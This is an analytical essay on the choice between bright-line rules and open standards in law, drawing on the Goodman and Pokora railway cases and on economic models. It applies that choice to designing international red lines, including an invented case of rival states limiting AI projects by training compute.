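# Bright-line rules and standards as a guide to designing red lines

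## What a rule, a standard and a red line are

A legislature that wants to stop people driving dangerously fast can forbid them to drive faster than 55 miles per hour, or it can require them to drive at a safe speed. Lawyers call the 55-mile limit a bright-line rule, or just a rule. Lawmakers fix its content before anyone gets into a car, and a police officer needs only the car's speed to apply it. The safe-speed requirement is a standard. What it means for a particular driver on a particular road becomes clear only when somebody, usually a judge or a jury, decides afterward whether the driver's speed was safe.

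Legal scholars have long debated the choice between rules and standards, mostly in domestic law. In a preliminary draft, *Rules and Standards in International Law*, Bodansky (2003) observed that international law had received much less of this attention. But governments face the same choice whenever one tells another what it must not do, or two accept a limit on both.

### Two railway crossings

The usual American illustration is a pair of Supreme Court cases about drivers hit by trains at crossings. In both, the railway pleaded contributory negligence, arguing that the driver's own carelessness had helped cause the accident. At the time, proving this would defeat the whole claim.

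Nathan Goodman was driving a truck in daylight towards a crossing he knew. A building 243 feet up the line blocked his view until, on his widow's account, he was about twenty feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles per hour. A train doing at least sixty killed him, and his widow sued and won before a jury. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Company v. Goodman, Administratrix* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, overturned her award. A driver knows that he must stop for the train, Holmes reasoned, because the train will not stop for him. So a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look, and one who trusts his ears alone does so at his own risk. Juries normally decide what due care requires, but Holmes thought that where the right conduct is clear the courts should settle it once and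 for everybody. (He called the result a "standard of conduct". In the vocabulary that later writers adopted, it is a rule.)

John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped before the railroad tracks, looked north and saw only a string of box cars on the nearest track. He listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on. A passenger train hit him on the next track. The trial judge ruled against him without letting the jury decide, and the appeals court upheld the ruling, relying on Goodman's case. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a jury had to decide whether "reasonable caution" forbade Pokora to go forward on hearing alone.

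Cardozo's reasons are practical. Hardly anyone gets out of a truck to inspect a railway line, and doing so is often useless and sometimes dangerous. A train at thirty miles per hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so it may come into sight just as the driver turns his back to return to his seat. Pokora also had no good place to leave the truck. If he had left it on the side track, the railway might have shunted the box cars into it. If he had left it at the kerb, the walk back would have been so long that a line he had seen to be clear might no longer be clear.

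The two decisions disagree less than their pairing in textbooks suggests. Cardozo called the outcome in Goodman's case correct because, by his reading, Goodman had a clear eighteen feet in which the train was plainly visible, and he failed to look. Cardozo rejected the general duty to get out, which he regarded as a remark that the earlier case had not needed. Applied to Pokora, that duty would have faulted a man for skipping a precaution that might not have helped him. A rule is over-inclusive when, as here, it catches conduct that does not cause the harm it aims to prevent, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that does. Bodansky's example of under-inclusion is a ban on driving cars in a park, which still allows motorcycles and trucks. Cardozo's approach also had a drawback, since a driver at a blind crossing after 1934 had less idea beforehand of what a jury might later think he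 should have done.

### When lawmakers settle the content

The definition that has proved most useful comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis by a Harvard law professor. A rule is a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard is one whose content is set afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives water pollution as an example. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard forbids the release of hazardous substances, and a court decides after a release whether the substance was hazardous. Somebody has to find out which chemicals are dangerous either way, so the drafter is choosing when that work happens and who does it. In Kaplow's account, rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply.

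Whether a limit works as a rule or a standard depends on what people can know when they decide, not on its wording alone. Suppose the law forbids only "hazardous" releases, but everyone knows that the courts will rely on a recent government study that ranks chemicals by danger. Kaplow treats that law as essentially a rule, because firms can look up the answer before they act. Similarly, an open phrase in a treaty between two governments can work as a rule if both already know how they will read it.

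Rules and standards can each be simple or complex, though people tend to assume that rules are crude and standards subtle. Kaplow separates how many distinctions a law draws from whether someone draws them before or after people act.

| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Content settled before people act (rule)** | No driving above 55 miles per hour | A tax code, or a scheme that fixes the routes on which trucks may carry each hazardous substance |
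| **Content settled afterwards (standard)** | "Drive at a safe speed", in a minor collision case where the court looks at a handful of facts | Proportionality in the law of war, which weighs the harm of an attack against its military benefit on all the facts |

The lower left cell is easy to overlook. A court applying a standard may in principle consider everything, but in an ordinary negligence suit with little money at stake, nobody commissions expert studies and the judge will not spend weeks on the file. Kaplow points out that a jury simply asked how much tax somebody ought to pay would give a far cruder answer than the tax code does.

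People who complain that a fixed line is too blunt are often objecting to how few distinctions it makes, rather than to its being set in advance. A legislature that finds 55 miles per hour too crude can set other limits for trucks, for rain and for roads near schools, and drivers can still know the limit before they set out. More detailed rules are harder for officials to write and for drivers to learn. Kaplow thinks the learning is less of a burden than it looks. Most motorists will never read the rules on routes for hazardous cargo, but the hauliers who carry it every week will, and they are the people whose conduct matters.

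### Rules loosen and standards harden

Rules and standards become more like each other over time. Lawmakers who set a speed limit soon find that it makes no sense for an ambulance, so they write an exception. Applying the rule then requires judgment, such as whether the exception covers a private car carrying a woman in labour. Standards become more like rules as courts decide cases. Once a court has ruled that a practice is careless, everyone in the trade can treat that ruling as a rule. Kaplow describes precedent as converting a standard into a rule, perhaps only partially. Bodansky concludes that the two forms lie on a continuum and differ in degree.

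The crossing cases fall at several points between a pure rule and a pure standard. Cardozo listed the positions that American courts had taken. Pennsylvania's courts and some others required drivers to stop before every crossing, however clear the view, which is about as pure a rule as law offers. Holmes's version was looser, because a driver had to get out only if he could not otherwise be sure, and deciding whether he could be sure takes some judgment. Most state courts required drivers to look and listen, but whether they also had to stop depended on the circumstances and was generally a question for the jury. Pokora's "reasonable caution" is closer still to a pure standard.

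A rule and a standard can also apply to the same place at the same time. An Illinois statute required every locomotive to carry a bell of at least thirty pounds and a steam whistle, and required the crew to sound one of them from eighty rods (a quarter of a mile) before a crossing until the engine reached it. The railway was therefore subject to a rule at the same crossing where Pokora was subject to a standard. Cardozo also wrote that the railway's duty went beyond the signals if it knew that obstructions had made the crossing especially dangerous, which adds a standard to the rule.

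Standards do not always turn into rules. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, studied how lower courts build smaller rules, for their own convenience, on standards the U.S. Supreme Court has chosen. In several cases the Court has told them to stop and to apply the standard in its open form. A standard can also stay open for lack of cases, which is the likelier reason in agreements between states. Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, counted 154 disputes and advisory opinions at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears cases between states, from 1946 to the time they wrote. That is little more than two a year, and most concerned matters such as maritime rights and debt. Two governments that agree to avoid "dangerous" conduct therefore cannot expect a court to clarify the term soon.

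### Red lines

A red line is a limit that a state declares or agrees, with a response expected if somebody crosses it. Robinson and colleagues discuss the declared kind. They class red lines as coercive diplomacy, the use of threats to change what another government does, and distinguish two purposes. A deterrent red line tells the other side not to start something, and it can stand for years. US President Obama drew one when he threatened a response if the Syrian government used chemical weapons in its civil war. A compellent red line demands a change, usually by a deadline, as Turkey did in 1998 when it told Syria to expel the Kurdish armed group PKK. It is easier to tell whether a compellent threat has succeeded. If Syria expels the PKK, the threat has probably worked, but a government that never uses a weapon may never have intended to.

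A red line can be a rule or a standard. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew his on a chart at the United Nations, at a given stage of Iran's uranium enrichment. That is a rule, since an inspector with access and instruments could say whether Iran had passed the mark. Robinson and colleagues also mention red lines against the purposeful concealment of nuclear work. Those are standards, because somebody has to judge after the event why a government kept a building secret.

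A red line can be a threat that one state makes alone or a limit that two states accept, and the difference matters. The state that draws a line alone chooses its wording, binds only the other side and can drop it at will. The target has agreed to nothing, and the conduct it is warned against may be legal. Robinson and colleagues, for example, read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as prohibiting only the actual production of nuclear weapons, so a government may claim a right to every step short of that. When two states accept a limit, both help write it, both are bound by it and, in most cases, both judge whether it has been crossed. Bodansky expects this to pull each government towards a tight rule for its rival and a loose standard for itself.

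International law makes it hard for a state acting alone to justify a threat of military force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten force as well as to use it. It is less certain whether this covers purely deterrent threats. Robinson and colleagues report that the International Court of Justice considered such threats in an advisory opinion but declined to say whether they were lawful. Carrying out the threat is even harder to justify. The Charter lets a state use force on its own decision only in self-defence against an armed attack, and enriching uranium is not an armed attack. The Security Council can authorise force, but that takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Robinson and colleagues concluded that American strikes on the Syrian government would be illegal in virtually any scenario, even though the use of chemical weapons itself violated international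 law.

The law of self-defence also involves a choice between a rule and a standard. Bodansky compares the UN Charter's trigger, an armed attack, with the older formula that the American statesman Daniel Webster gave in the nineteenth-century *Caroline* dispute, which allowed self-defence when the need was immediate and overwhelming and left no alternative. Webster's formula is a standard, and a government enforcing a red line would find it much easier to argue that it had met this standard than that an armed attack had occurred.

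Robinson and colleagues think that these legal limits make military red lines less credible, since a target may doubt that the threatening state will break the law to carry out its threat. They support this with reasoning and examples but do not measure the effect, and they acknowledge that legal considerations do not always decide what governments do. Economic threats mostly avoid this problem because states may impose sanctions unless an agreement forbids them. In 1992, an American threat of sanctions over a secretly built reactor helped bring Algeria into the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

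A side that crosses an agreed limit breaches a legal obligation it took on itself. Under some agreements, such as trade agreements, the injured side may then retaliate in kind. Arms control agreements generally do not allow that, and the ban on using force still applies. An agreed limit does let the injured state point to the other's own promise.

### Two trade-offs and an invented case

One trade-off in drafting a red line, alone or jointly, is between predictability and accuracy. A fixed line tells both governments in advance what they may do, but it will forbid some harmless acts (over-inclusion) or allow some harmful ones (under-inclusion). The errors depend on where the line is drawn. In the nuclear case, a line at producing highly enriched uranium, an early stage, will catch some governments that want no weapon. A line at making plutonium metal, one of the few steps without a plausible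 civilian explanation, would catch almost no innocent government, but by then most of what the line was meant to prevent has already happened. A standard ("no preparations for a nuclear weapon") could in principle sort these cases correctly, but each government would have to guess how the other will judge.

The other trade-off is between evasion at the margin and discretion. Evasion at the margin means changing one's conduct just enough to fall outside a rule while keeping most of what the rule was meant to stop. A firm that knows exactly where a tax begins can arrange its affairs to stay just short of it, and Kaplow accepts that uncertainty about the law may be an advantage when the aim is to stop evasion. But an open test can prevent such gaming only if someone else applies it, and Bodansky warns that people with discretion may indulge their own preferences. Rival governments usually have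 no neutral person to whom they can give that discretion.

An invented example makes both trade-offs easier to follow. Two rival states run 100 AI projects a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. Each dangerous project that a limit misses causes a loss of 20 arbitrary units, and each harmless project it stops causes a loss of 1 unit.

The two states could write their limit as a rule that forbids any project above a fixed amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Each government would then know before a project starts whether it is allowed, but could also plan a project to finish slightly under the limit. Or they could write a standard that forbids any project posing a serious danger to the other state. This would forbid a small project with an alarming purpose and allow a large harmless one, provided that the two governments could agree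 on which projects were seriously dangerous, or let someone they both trust decide.

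## Decide how much to settle before anyone acts

Kaplow treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of cost. A limit costs something when lawmakers write it, when people work out what it requires of them, and when an adjudicator decides whether somebody crossed it.

### Writing, learning and applying

In the water-pollution example, the list of banned substances is expensive to write because lawmakers must pay for studies of the chemicals and then decide how much risk to accept. But the list saves money later. A factory manager can read it instead of commissioning her own study and asking a lawyer to guess how a court would interpret the results. If the factory ends up in court, the judge can use the list too.

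Lawmakers write a rule once, but it saves work every time somebody has to decide what to release or a court has to judge a release. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same form. Kaplow's example is the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. Many small businesses handle these fluids, few could discover the effects on their own, and those that tried would repeat the same research. It makes sense for lawmakers to study the question once and publish the permitted methods. If hardly anyone uses a chemical, lawmakers might pay for the study and never see a case.

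The comparison reduces to simple arithmetic. A rule pays for itself when:

number of cases > (extra cost of writing the rule) ÷ (saving per case)

If a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard and saves $50,000 per case in advice and court time, it breaks even after 200 cases. That takes less than eleven weeks if the conduct comes up a thousand times a year. If it comes up five times a year, breaking even takes forty years, and lawmakers will probably have had to rewrite the rule by then.

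A "case" here is any occasion on which somebody has to find out what the limit allows. Most of these never reach a court, so the number of judgments can be a poor guide to whether a rule is worth writing. Kaplow points out that a field of law can govern a great deal of activity and still produce few reported judgments, because harm is rare, detection is unlikely or the parties settle. Conversely, courts hear many negligence suits, but some of them concern accidents so odd that nobody would have thought to write a rule for them. The cases also have to resemble each other for a rule to be worth its cost. If 200 decisions fall into 50 types, and each type needs its own $10 million study, each study covers only four decisions on average and a standard is far cheaper than a rule.

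### Conduct as well as costs

Besides saving fees in each case, a rule tends to improve compliance, because people who know what the law requires are more likely to do it. When finding out is expensive, Kaplow expects people to divide by how much they stand to gain. Those with little to gain drop the activity, even though the law might have allowed it. Those with a lot to gain go ahead and risk the penalty. Only the people in between pay to find out. A rule makes finding out cheaper, so more people do it.

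A rule can produce better conduct than a standard even where a court applying the standard would judge more accurately, because the court's finer distinctions affect what people do only if people can predict them. For example, suppose 100 workshops must each decide whether they may pour a particular solvent down the drain. An official list classifies nine solvents in ten correctly, and 90 of the workshops read it. Of those, 81 do the right thing, and if the other ten guess, about five get it right, for a total of 86. If a standard replaces the list, and the court applying it never makes a mistake but only 60 workshops can foresee its verdicts, the total is about 80, including 20 of the 40 that guess. If the court were predictable enough for 80 workshops to foresee its verdicts, the standard would do better than the list, with a total of about 90.

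The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends a good deal on who finds out what the law requires. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, a short talk from 1997, Eric Posner restates Kaplow's model case by case. If nobody looks up the law, whether it is a rule or a standard, the legislature only has to compare the cost of writing a rule with the cost of judging accidents under a standard (the cost per proceeding times the number of accidents it expects). If everybody takes legal advice under both, the legislature must also count their legal bills. If people will look up a rule but will not try to predict a standard, which Posner thinks plausible, the legislature should also count the better precautions that informed people take as a benefit of the rule. A real population includes people of each kind, so the legislature also needs to know the proportions.

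Posner then uses this list of quantities as an objection. If a legislature held hearings thorough enough to estimate them and show whether a rule is worth writing, the hearings would also reveal what the rule should say. The legislature might as well write it, and nobody would ever choose a standard. If the hearings are narrower, the legislature needs a way to decide whether they are worth holding, then a way to make that decision, and so on without end. Posner does not think this regress defeats economic analysis in general, but he thinks it is hard to ignore when the purpose of the analysis is to save lawmakers effort. He also sees little sign that lawmakers do the calculation. Legislatures mostly copy earlier laws, and courts look for similar cases.

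Posner seems to overstate the dilemma. A legislature can know that a country has thousands of dry cleaners and only a handful of firms using some rare reagent without knowing which of the fluids is poisonous. Those numbers are often enough to choose between a rule and a standard. His remark about copying is a stronger objection to Kaplow's model as a description of what lawmakers do, but Posner acknowledges that Kaplow is advising lawmakers rather than describing them.

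Posner also identifies a problem that the break-even formula leaves out. He borrows a story from the law professor Lawrence Lessig about Soviet motorcyclists around 1960. Helmets came only from the West, and the official press vilified people who wore them. No law banned helmets, but riders started wearing them only at night. Posner argues that people who cannot tell exactly what the authorities will punish overcomply, because they want to look like people with nothing to fear. A standard may therefore be a bad choice even for rare conduct that would hardly ever lead to a court case, which is where a standard does best under Kaplow's arithmetic. Posner adds that overcompliance may do less harm than it prevents, and he describes the talk's arguments as speculative.

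### What the drafters do not know

Drafters often choose a standard because they do not yet know where a line should go. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but did not specify a concentration. Scientists could not say with confidence which concentration would be dangerous, and governments disagreed about who should pay for staying below any given limit.

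Kaplow doubts that ignorance alone justifies leaving the law open. Waiting for cases is a slow way to learn, since each case gives a court one data point, and many courts settle a question knowing little more than they did when it first arose. Commissioning a study is usually quicker. Lawmakers can also write a rule based on what they know and amend it later, as they regularly do with tax codes, so that people have some guidance in the meantime. A standard can change without amendment, but it is harder to predict when people expect it to change.

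This advice is harder for states to follow. Amending an agreement requires the other side's consent, and a government that likes the existing number has good reason to refuse. In the climate case, governments did pay for the research, through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN scientific body. But they did not put a number for the overall goal into a treaty until the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aimed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C. Even then, the number was for temperature rather than concentration. The term had been open for 23 years. However, the convention's phrase stated a shared objective, and no government expected another to retaliate as soon as someone crossed it. An open term is more dangerous in a red line, because crossing the line is supposed to bring a response.

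In the climate case nobody had the missing information, but in other cases somebody has it and keeps it private. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. More capital makes the whole banking system safer, but it is more expensive for some banks to hold than for others, and only the bank knows its own cost. The regulator has to set one requirement for all banks. It can announce the requirement at the start (a rule), or it can tell banks to take due care, then set the requirement after seeing what they do (a standard). Under the standard, a bank that guessed too low has to raise more capital and pay an extra adjustment cost, while a bank that guessed too high can pay the same cost to reduce its capital.

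In their numerical example, high capital at one bank brings society a benefit of 0.5. It costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1, and adjusting later costs 0.05. The regulator does not know what share of banks are low-cost, so it treats every share from none to all as equally likely. Under a rule, requiring high capital would cost 0.55 per bank on average for a benefit of 0.5, so the regulator does best to require nothing, which gains nothing. Under a standard, the low-cost banks raise capital straight away and the high-cost banks wait, which shows the regulator the share of low-cost banks. It then requires high capital if more than 55% of banks have raised it, and otherwise does not. The expected gain is 0.076 per bank after adjustment costs. When the researchers make middling shares more likely than extreme ones, which reduces the regulator's initial uncertainty, the gain from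 the standard falls to 0.046.

So a standard can help a regulator gather information. This stops working if the cost of adjustment exceeds a low-cost bank's cost of compliance (0.1 in the example), because then all the banks make the same first move and the regulator learns nothing from it.

The other obstacle is size. A small bank cannot influence the eventual requirement, so it has no reason to pose. A single large bank can. In the model, one bank dealing alone with the regulator never reveals its costs by its first move. If adjustment is also expensive, the bank simply does nothing, knowing that the regulator will not insist on a costly correction later, and a regulator that expects this does better to commit itself to a rule. (This is not true at every level of adjustment cost. There is a middle range in which a standard beats a rule even for a single bank, because a high-cost bank would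 pay to reverse an expensive first step and a low-cost bank would not.)

Kotowski and colleagues assume a regulator that wants the best overall result and enforces the rules without error. Rival governments have no such regulator above them. But a red line between two states resembles the case of the single large bank, since each state knows that its own conduct will shape how the other reads the limit. Suppose two governments agree not to build anything "provocative" on a disputed island, and one of them builds a runway. The builder could foresee that the other government would have to either tolerate the runway or demand its removal, which would be expensive and might start a fight. A ban on runways would have forced both governments to face the question before construction began. A government that does not know its rival's costs therefore has a weaker reason to choose a standard than a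 regulator facing hundreds of small banks.

### Few cases and expensive mistakes

Kaplow's arithmetic seems to favor standards for most red lines. Over ten years, a government might have to respond to a naval blockade, a cyberattack on its power grid and the seizure of an island, which have almost nothing in common. Writing a rule for each is also expensive, since the other side may contest every word. If a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard and covers three cases, it has to save an average of over $3 million per case to recover the extra cost.

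The count is much higher if the limit covers something that states do routinely. In the invented example, the two rivals together run 100 AI projects a year. If somebody must check whether the limit allows each project, and the projects are similar enough for one rule to cover them, the two states reach 200 cases in two years. The relevant count is the number of decisions a limit governs, so a government that counts only the disputes it expects will underrate the value of a rule.

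Kaplow's model also leaves out what happens after a mistaken verdict. It includes the cost of proceedings and the harm that badly informed people do, but it concerns ordinary law, where the loser of a case pays a penalty and the matter usually ends. If a government wrongly concludes that its rival has crossed a red line, it may impose sanctions, abandon the agreement or attack, and the rival, believing itself innocent, may respond in kind.

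A rough way to include this is to add it to the saving per case:

saving per case = saving in advice and judging + (extra chance of a mistaken response under the standard × the loss it causes)

With the same $10 million and $50,000, suppose that a standard also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per case of a mistaken response costing $1 billion. The saving per case rises by $1 million to $1.05 million, and the break-even point falls from 200 cases to ten. If the chance is one in a million, the saving rises by only $1,000, which barely changes the answer. These probabilities are made up, and a drafter would have great trouble estimating real ones, which is Posner's complaint again. But the calculation shows that a shortage of cases is not enough reason to choose a standard when a single error could be very expensive.

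A rule can also make mistakes by missing conduct that a careful judge would have caught. In the invented example, each missed dangerous project costs 20 units, so with no limit the ten dangerous projects cost 200 units a year. Suppose a standard would catch two dangerous projects a year that a rule would miss, and that the two do equally well otherwise. The standard then saves 40 units a year. But suppose the governments sometimes disagree over a verdict under the standard, and each dispute costs 200 units. With one dispute every ten years, the average cost is 20 units a year and the standard is still the better choice. With one every five years, the average cost is 40 units a year, which cancels the standard's advantage. With one a year, the disputes cost as much as having no limit, even if the standard catches every dangerous project. The choice therefore depends on how often these two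 governments would interpret the same facts differently, and governments that trust each other a little can use more open terms than governments that do not.

States can avoid some of these quarrels by judging a project before it starts. Kaplow notes that the difference between rules and standards may hardly matter for licences, because either way the decision comes before the conduct. If each government had to submit its projects to the other in advance, the two could apply an open test such as "serious danger" one project at a time. Wrongly blocking a harmless project would then mean a loss of 1 unit, and neither side would be accused of cheating. But each government would have to show its plans to its rival, and a rival that wanted to slow it down could object to everything.

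## Decide how precisely each side must know the limit in advance

Unless two governments vet each other's projects in advance, each has to act on its own guess about what the limit allows. An unsure government might be cautious, or it might exploit the doubt. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, worked out when to expect each response.

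One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks that may set fire to nearby fields. The railway earns more if it runs more trains and spends less on spark arresters, but then more crops burn. A court decides afterwards how much risk was acceptable, so the railway can only estimate the limit in advance. If it exceeds the limit, it pays for the damage.

The railway might get away with too much risk, which gives it less reason to hold back. But each reduction in risk also improves its chance of paying nothing at all, which gives it a reason to hold back further than it should. At the level of risk that would be best for everyone, the railway will want to cut back further if:

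rise in the chance of liability per extra unit of risk × total expected damage > chance of escaping liability × rise in expected damage per extra unit of risk

If the right side is larger, the railway will take too much risk. The left side uses the total damage because a railway slightly over the line pays for all the damage, not only the extra damage from crossing it. Calfee and Craswell find that if it paid only for the extra damage, uncertainty about the line would always lead it to take too much risk.

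### A builder who is unsure of the limit

Suppose a state has agreed to build no more than 100 units of some weapon. Each unit is worth 1 to the state, it can build at most 125, and its rival will impose a penalty of 40 if it concludes that the state has broken the limit. If the state knows that the limit is exactly 100, it builds 100 and gains 100, because building all 125 would leave it with only 125 − 40 = 85.

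Now suppose the wording is slightly vague. The state is sure that its rival will accept 90 units and will not accept 110, and the chance of a penalty rises by 5 percentage points per unit in between. The 91st unit brings a gain of 1 but adds 5% of 40, or 2, to the expected penalty. The same is true of every unit up to 110, so the state stops at 90.

If the wording is very vague, the chance of a penalty might rise from 0 at 50 units to 1 at 150. Each extra unit adds 0.4 to the expected penalty, which is less than the unit is worth, so the state builds all 125. It accepts a 75% chance of the penalty and expects to gain 125 − 30 = 95.

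| Where the state thinks the limit is | Units it builds | Expected gain | Penalty needed to stop it building 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100 | 100 | More than 25 |
| Anywhere from 90 to 110 | 90 | 90 | More than 35 |
| Anywhere from 50 to 150 | 125 | 95 | More than 100 |

The state's estimate of the limit is right on average in all three cases. Calfee and Craswell argue more generally that legal errors can change conduct even when they don't lean one way, contrary to earlier writers who thought only biased errors would.

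The vagueness leaves the state worse off in both cases, even when it builds more. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use similar reasoning to explain why large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. Here, a state that expects a limit between 90 and 110 would be better off with a known limit of 91. If the range is 50 to 150, the rival is worse off too, because it faces 125 units instead of 100 and has to impose a penalty three times out of four. Both governments would then be better off with a known limit of 100.

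With a penalty of 40, the state switches from caution to building everything once the range is wider than 30 units (85 to 115). A real state would probably change more gradually, since the last few weapons are usually worth less to it than the first. But a drafter who adds a little vagueness to encourage caution would still have trouble knowing when more would make the state less cautious.

Precise wording does not remove the uncertainty if the rival cannot count accurately. Calfee and Craswell note that an earlier model by the economist Peter Diamond, in which the limit is certain but courts mismeasure conduct, gives people the same incentives at the margin as an uncertain limit. If a treaty sets the limit at 100 units and the rival's satellite counts can be wrong by ten either way, the builder may still stop at 90.

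A larger penalty is an imperfect remedy. When the range is 50 to 150, a penalty above 100 stops the state from building 125, but it then builds only 50. No fixed penalty makes it choose 100, but one that grows with the size of the violation can. Suppose the rival imposes a loss of 2 for each unit above the limit it settles on. At 100 units, there is an even chance that the limit was lower, so one more unit loses the state 1 on average, which equals the unit's value. The state stops at 100 whether the range is narrow or wide. This follows Calfee and Craswell's result that dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment works if the penalty covers only the excess. A government can raise a tariff in steps or match its rival's extra weapons one by one, but it cannot easily scale a military strike or its withdrawal from a treaty.

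### How people read open terms

The builder in this example estimates the odds correctly. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, argues that people often do not, and that their mistakes are partly predictable. In one set of experiments he describes, people who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing. Similarly, he expects drivers to believe that their own speed is reasonable. These self-serving readings push people towards less caution under a standard, whereas economists usually predict that people who dislike risk will be too careful. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion does push people towards caution when a violation makes them liable for the full damage.

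A modest bias can matter a great deal. If the builder thinks the limit is between 100 and 120, but its rival will put it between 90 and 110, the builder will stop at 100 and believe it is safe, but it will have a 50% chance of a penalty. It will probably regard the penalty as unprovoked, while its rival will regard it as fair.

Korobkin also expects adjudicators to make mistakes under standards, because people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Warning or training them does not help much. A government whose test missile hits a fishing boat will therefore seem more reckless than one that took the same risk and hit nothing. A rule leaves less room for this mistake, because nobody has to judge how reckless the government was.

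But clear rules have psychological drawbacks too. Some neighbours will turn their music down because a noise limit of 100 decibels tells them what other people expect, but others who would have turned it down anyway may conclude that 99 decibels is polite. People also value things more when they already own them. In experiments that Korobkin cites, people valued clean air more when told they had a right to it than when told a manufacturer had a right to pollute it. A government with an undisputed right to 100 weapons might likewise demand more in return for going down to 80 than one that was never sure how many it could have. Korobkin doubts that these findings favour either rules or standards in general.

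Experiments that directly compare clear and unclear limits have produced mixed results. In *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms. The form of the law made a difference only when it interacted with those norms.

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, found a more direct effect. In experiments with 3,226 American online workers and real money at stake, ambiguity substantially reduced compliance with a rule. Seeing somebody else bend or break the rule also reduced compliance, but seeing somebody comply did not increase it. Ambiguity and a bad example together reduced compliance no more than either alone, which suggests that many people comply until they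 have an excuse not to. Social norms seem to be the reason, since participants in follow-up experiments disapproved less of bending an ambiguous rule.

These participants were individuals with small sums at stake, whereas a foreign ministry has lawyers and more time to think. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an economic analysis meant to stay close to legal practice, is perhaps a better guide to parties that take advice. It concludes that less uncertainty tends to lead them to take more compliant positions and leaves them better off. None of this evidence measures what governments do, but it gives little support to the idea that a vague limit will generally make the other side more careful.

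### Holding back only if the other side does

When two states accept the same limit, each cares about what the other will do. Bodansky applies the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which both sides do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each is tempted to let the other hold back alone. A state in this position will not hold back without some assurance that its rival will too, so it needs to know beforehand exactly what the rival must do. Bodansky thinks a duty to take reasonable measures against greenhouse gas emissions would achieve little because each government would wait to see what the others did. The Kyoto Protocol instead gave each industrialised country a specific limit. He gives the same explanation for the use of rules in arms control.

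Suppose two states promise to keep only a "reasonable" number of missiles. One has a longer border and thinks it should have ten more than its neighbour, but the neighbour thinks they should have the same number. The first builds 110 to the neighbour's 100. The neighbour goes up to 110, the first goes up to 120, and so on. Neither has broken the promise as it understands it. Limits of 110 and 100 would stop this, and so would 105 each. Either government might think the split unfair, but it could see whether the other was keeping to it.

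Rivals sometimes find such a line without negotiating. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that they tend to settle on limits that stand out from the alternatives, because each can expect the other to notice the same one. His best-known example is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use on the battlefield. A limit of "no gas" spared them from having to agree on how much gas could be used, where and against whom. A small, confined use of gas might be less cruel than much of what armies do with explosives, but an enemy who sees the first gas shell cannot tell where the use will stop.

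A conspicuous line can therefore be useful even if it does not track harm very well. Rothkopf (2013), in *Red-Line Follies*, considered this poor match with harm a serious fault in Obama's red line on chemical weapons in Syria. By the United Nations' count, conventional weapons had already killed more than 70,000 people there in two years, and he called the distinction arbitrary and morally questionable. Schelling's argument does not answer the moral objection, but it suggests why a ban on one kind of weapon may be easier to hold than a demand to stop killing so many people, which would start an argument about how many is too many. However, Schelling was describing limits that both sides observe because each gains from the other's restraint, whereas Obama was threatening the Syrian government and offered no restraint in return.

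Rothkopf also complained that Obama had declared the line before deciding what he would do if Syria crossed it. When evidence of a crossing emerged, American officials gave mixed signals about whether Syria had crossed the line and what would follow. In the builder example, doubt about the response can lead the state to exceed even an exact limit of 100. It will build 125 if it thinks the chance of the 40-unit penalty is below 62.5%, because the expected penalty is then less than the 25 it gains by building more.

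### Leaving the limit vague on purpose

Governments nevertheless choose vague limits, sometimes for good reasons. One reason is that uncertainty can make a rival stop earlier. The state in the example stopped at 90 when it was slightly unsure of the limit, but would have built another ten units if its rival had announced a limit of exactly 100. A government that dislikes everything its rival does just short of the line may therefore prefer to leave the line vague.

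A vague limit needs a larger penalty to work. If the state knows the limit is 100, any penalty above 25 is enough, but if it thinks the limit is somewhere from 90 to 110, the penalty has to exceed 35, the gain from going from 90 to 125. The state also has to believe that its rival will respond to conduct that is clearly over the limit. Vagueness about the limit may make a strong threat deter more, but it makes a weak threat less effective.

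The other side may also learn where the limit is. A government can build two extra units, see whether anyone objects, and build two more. *Probabilistic Compliance* describes a similar problem in domestic law, where the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still ambiguous. A state that repeats a vague warning but lets each small step pass will soon reveal much about its real limit to its rival.

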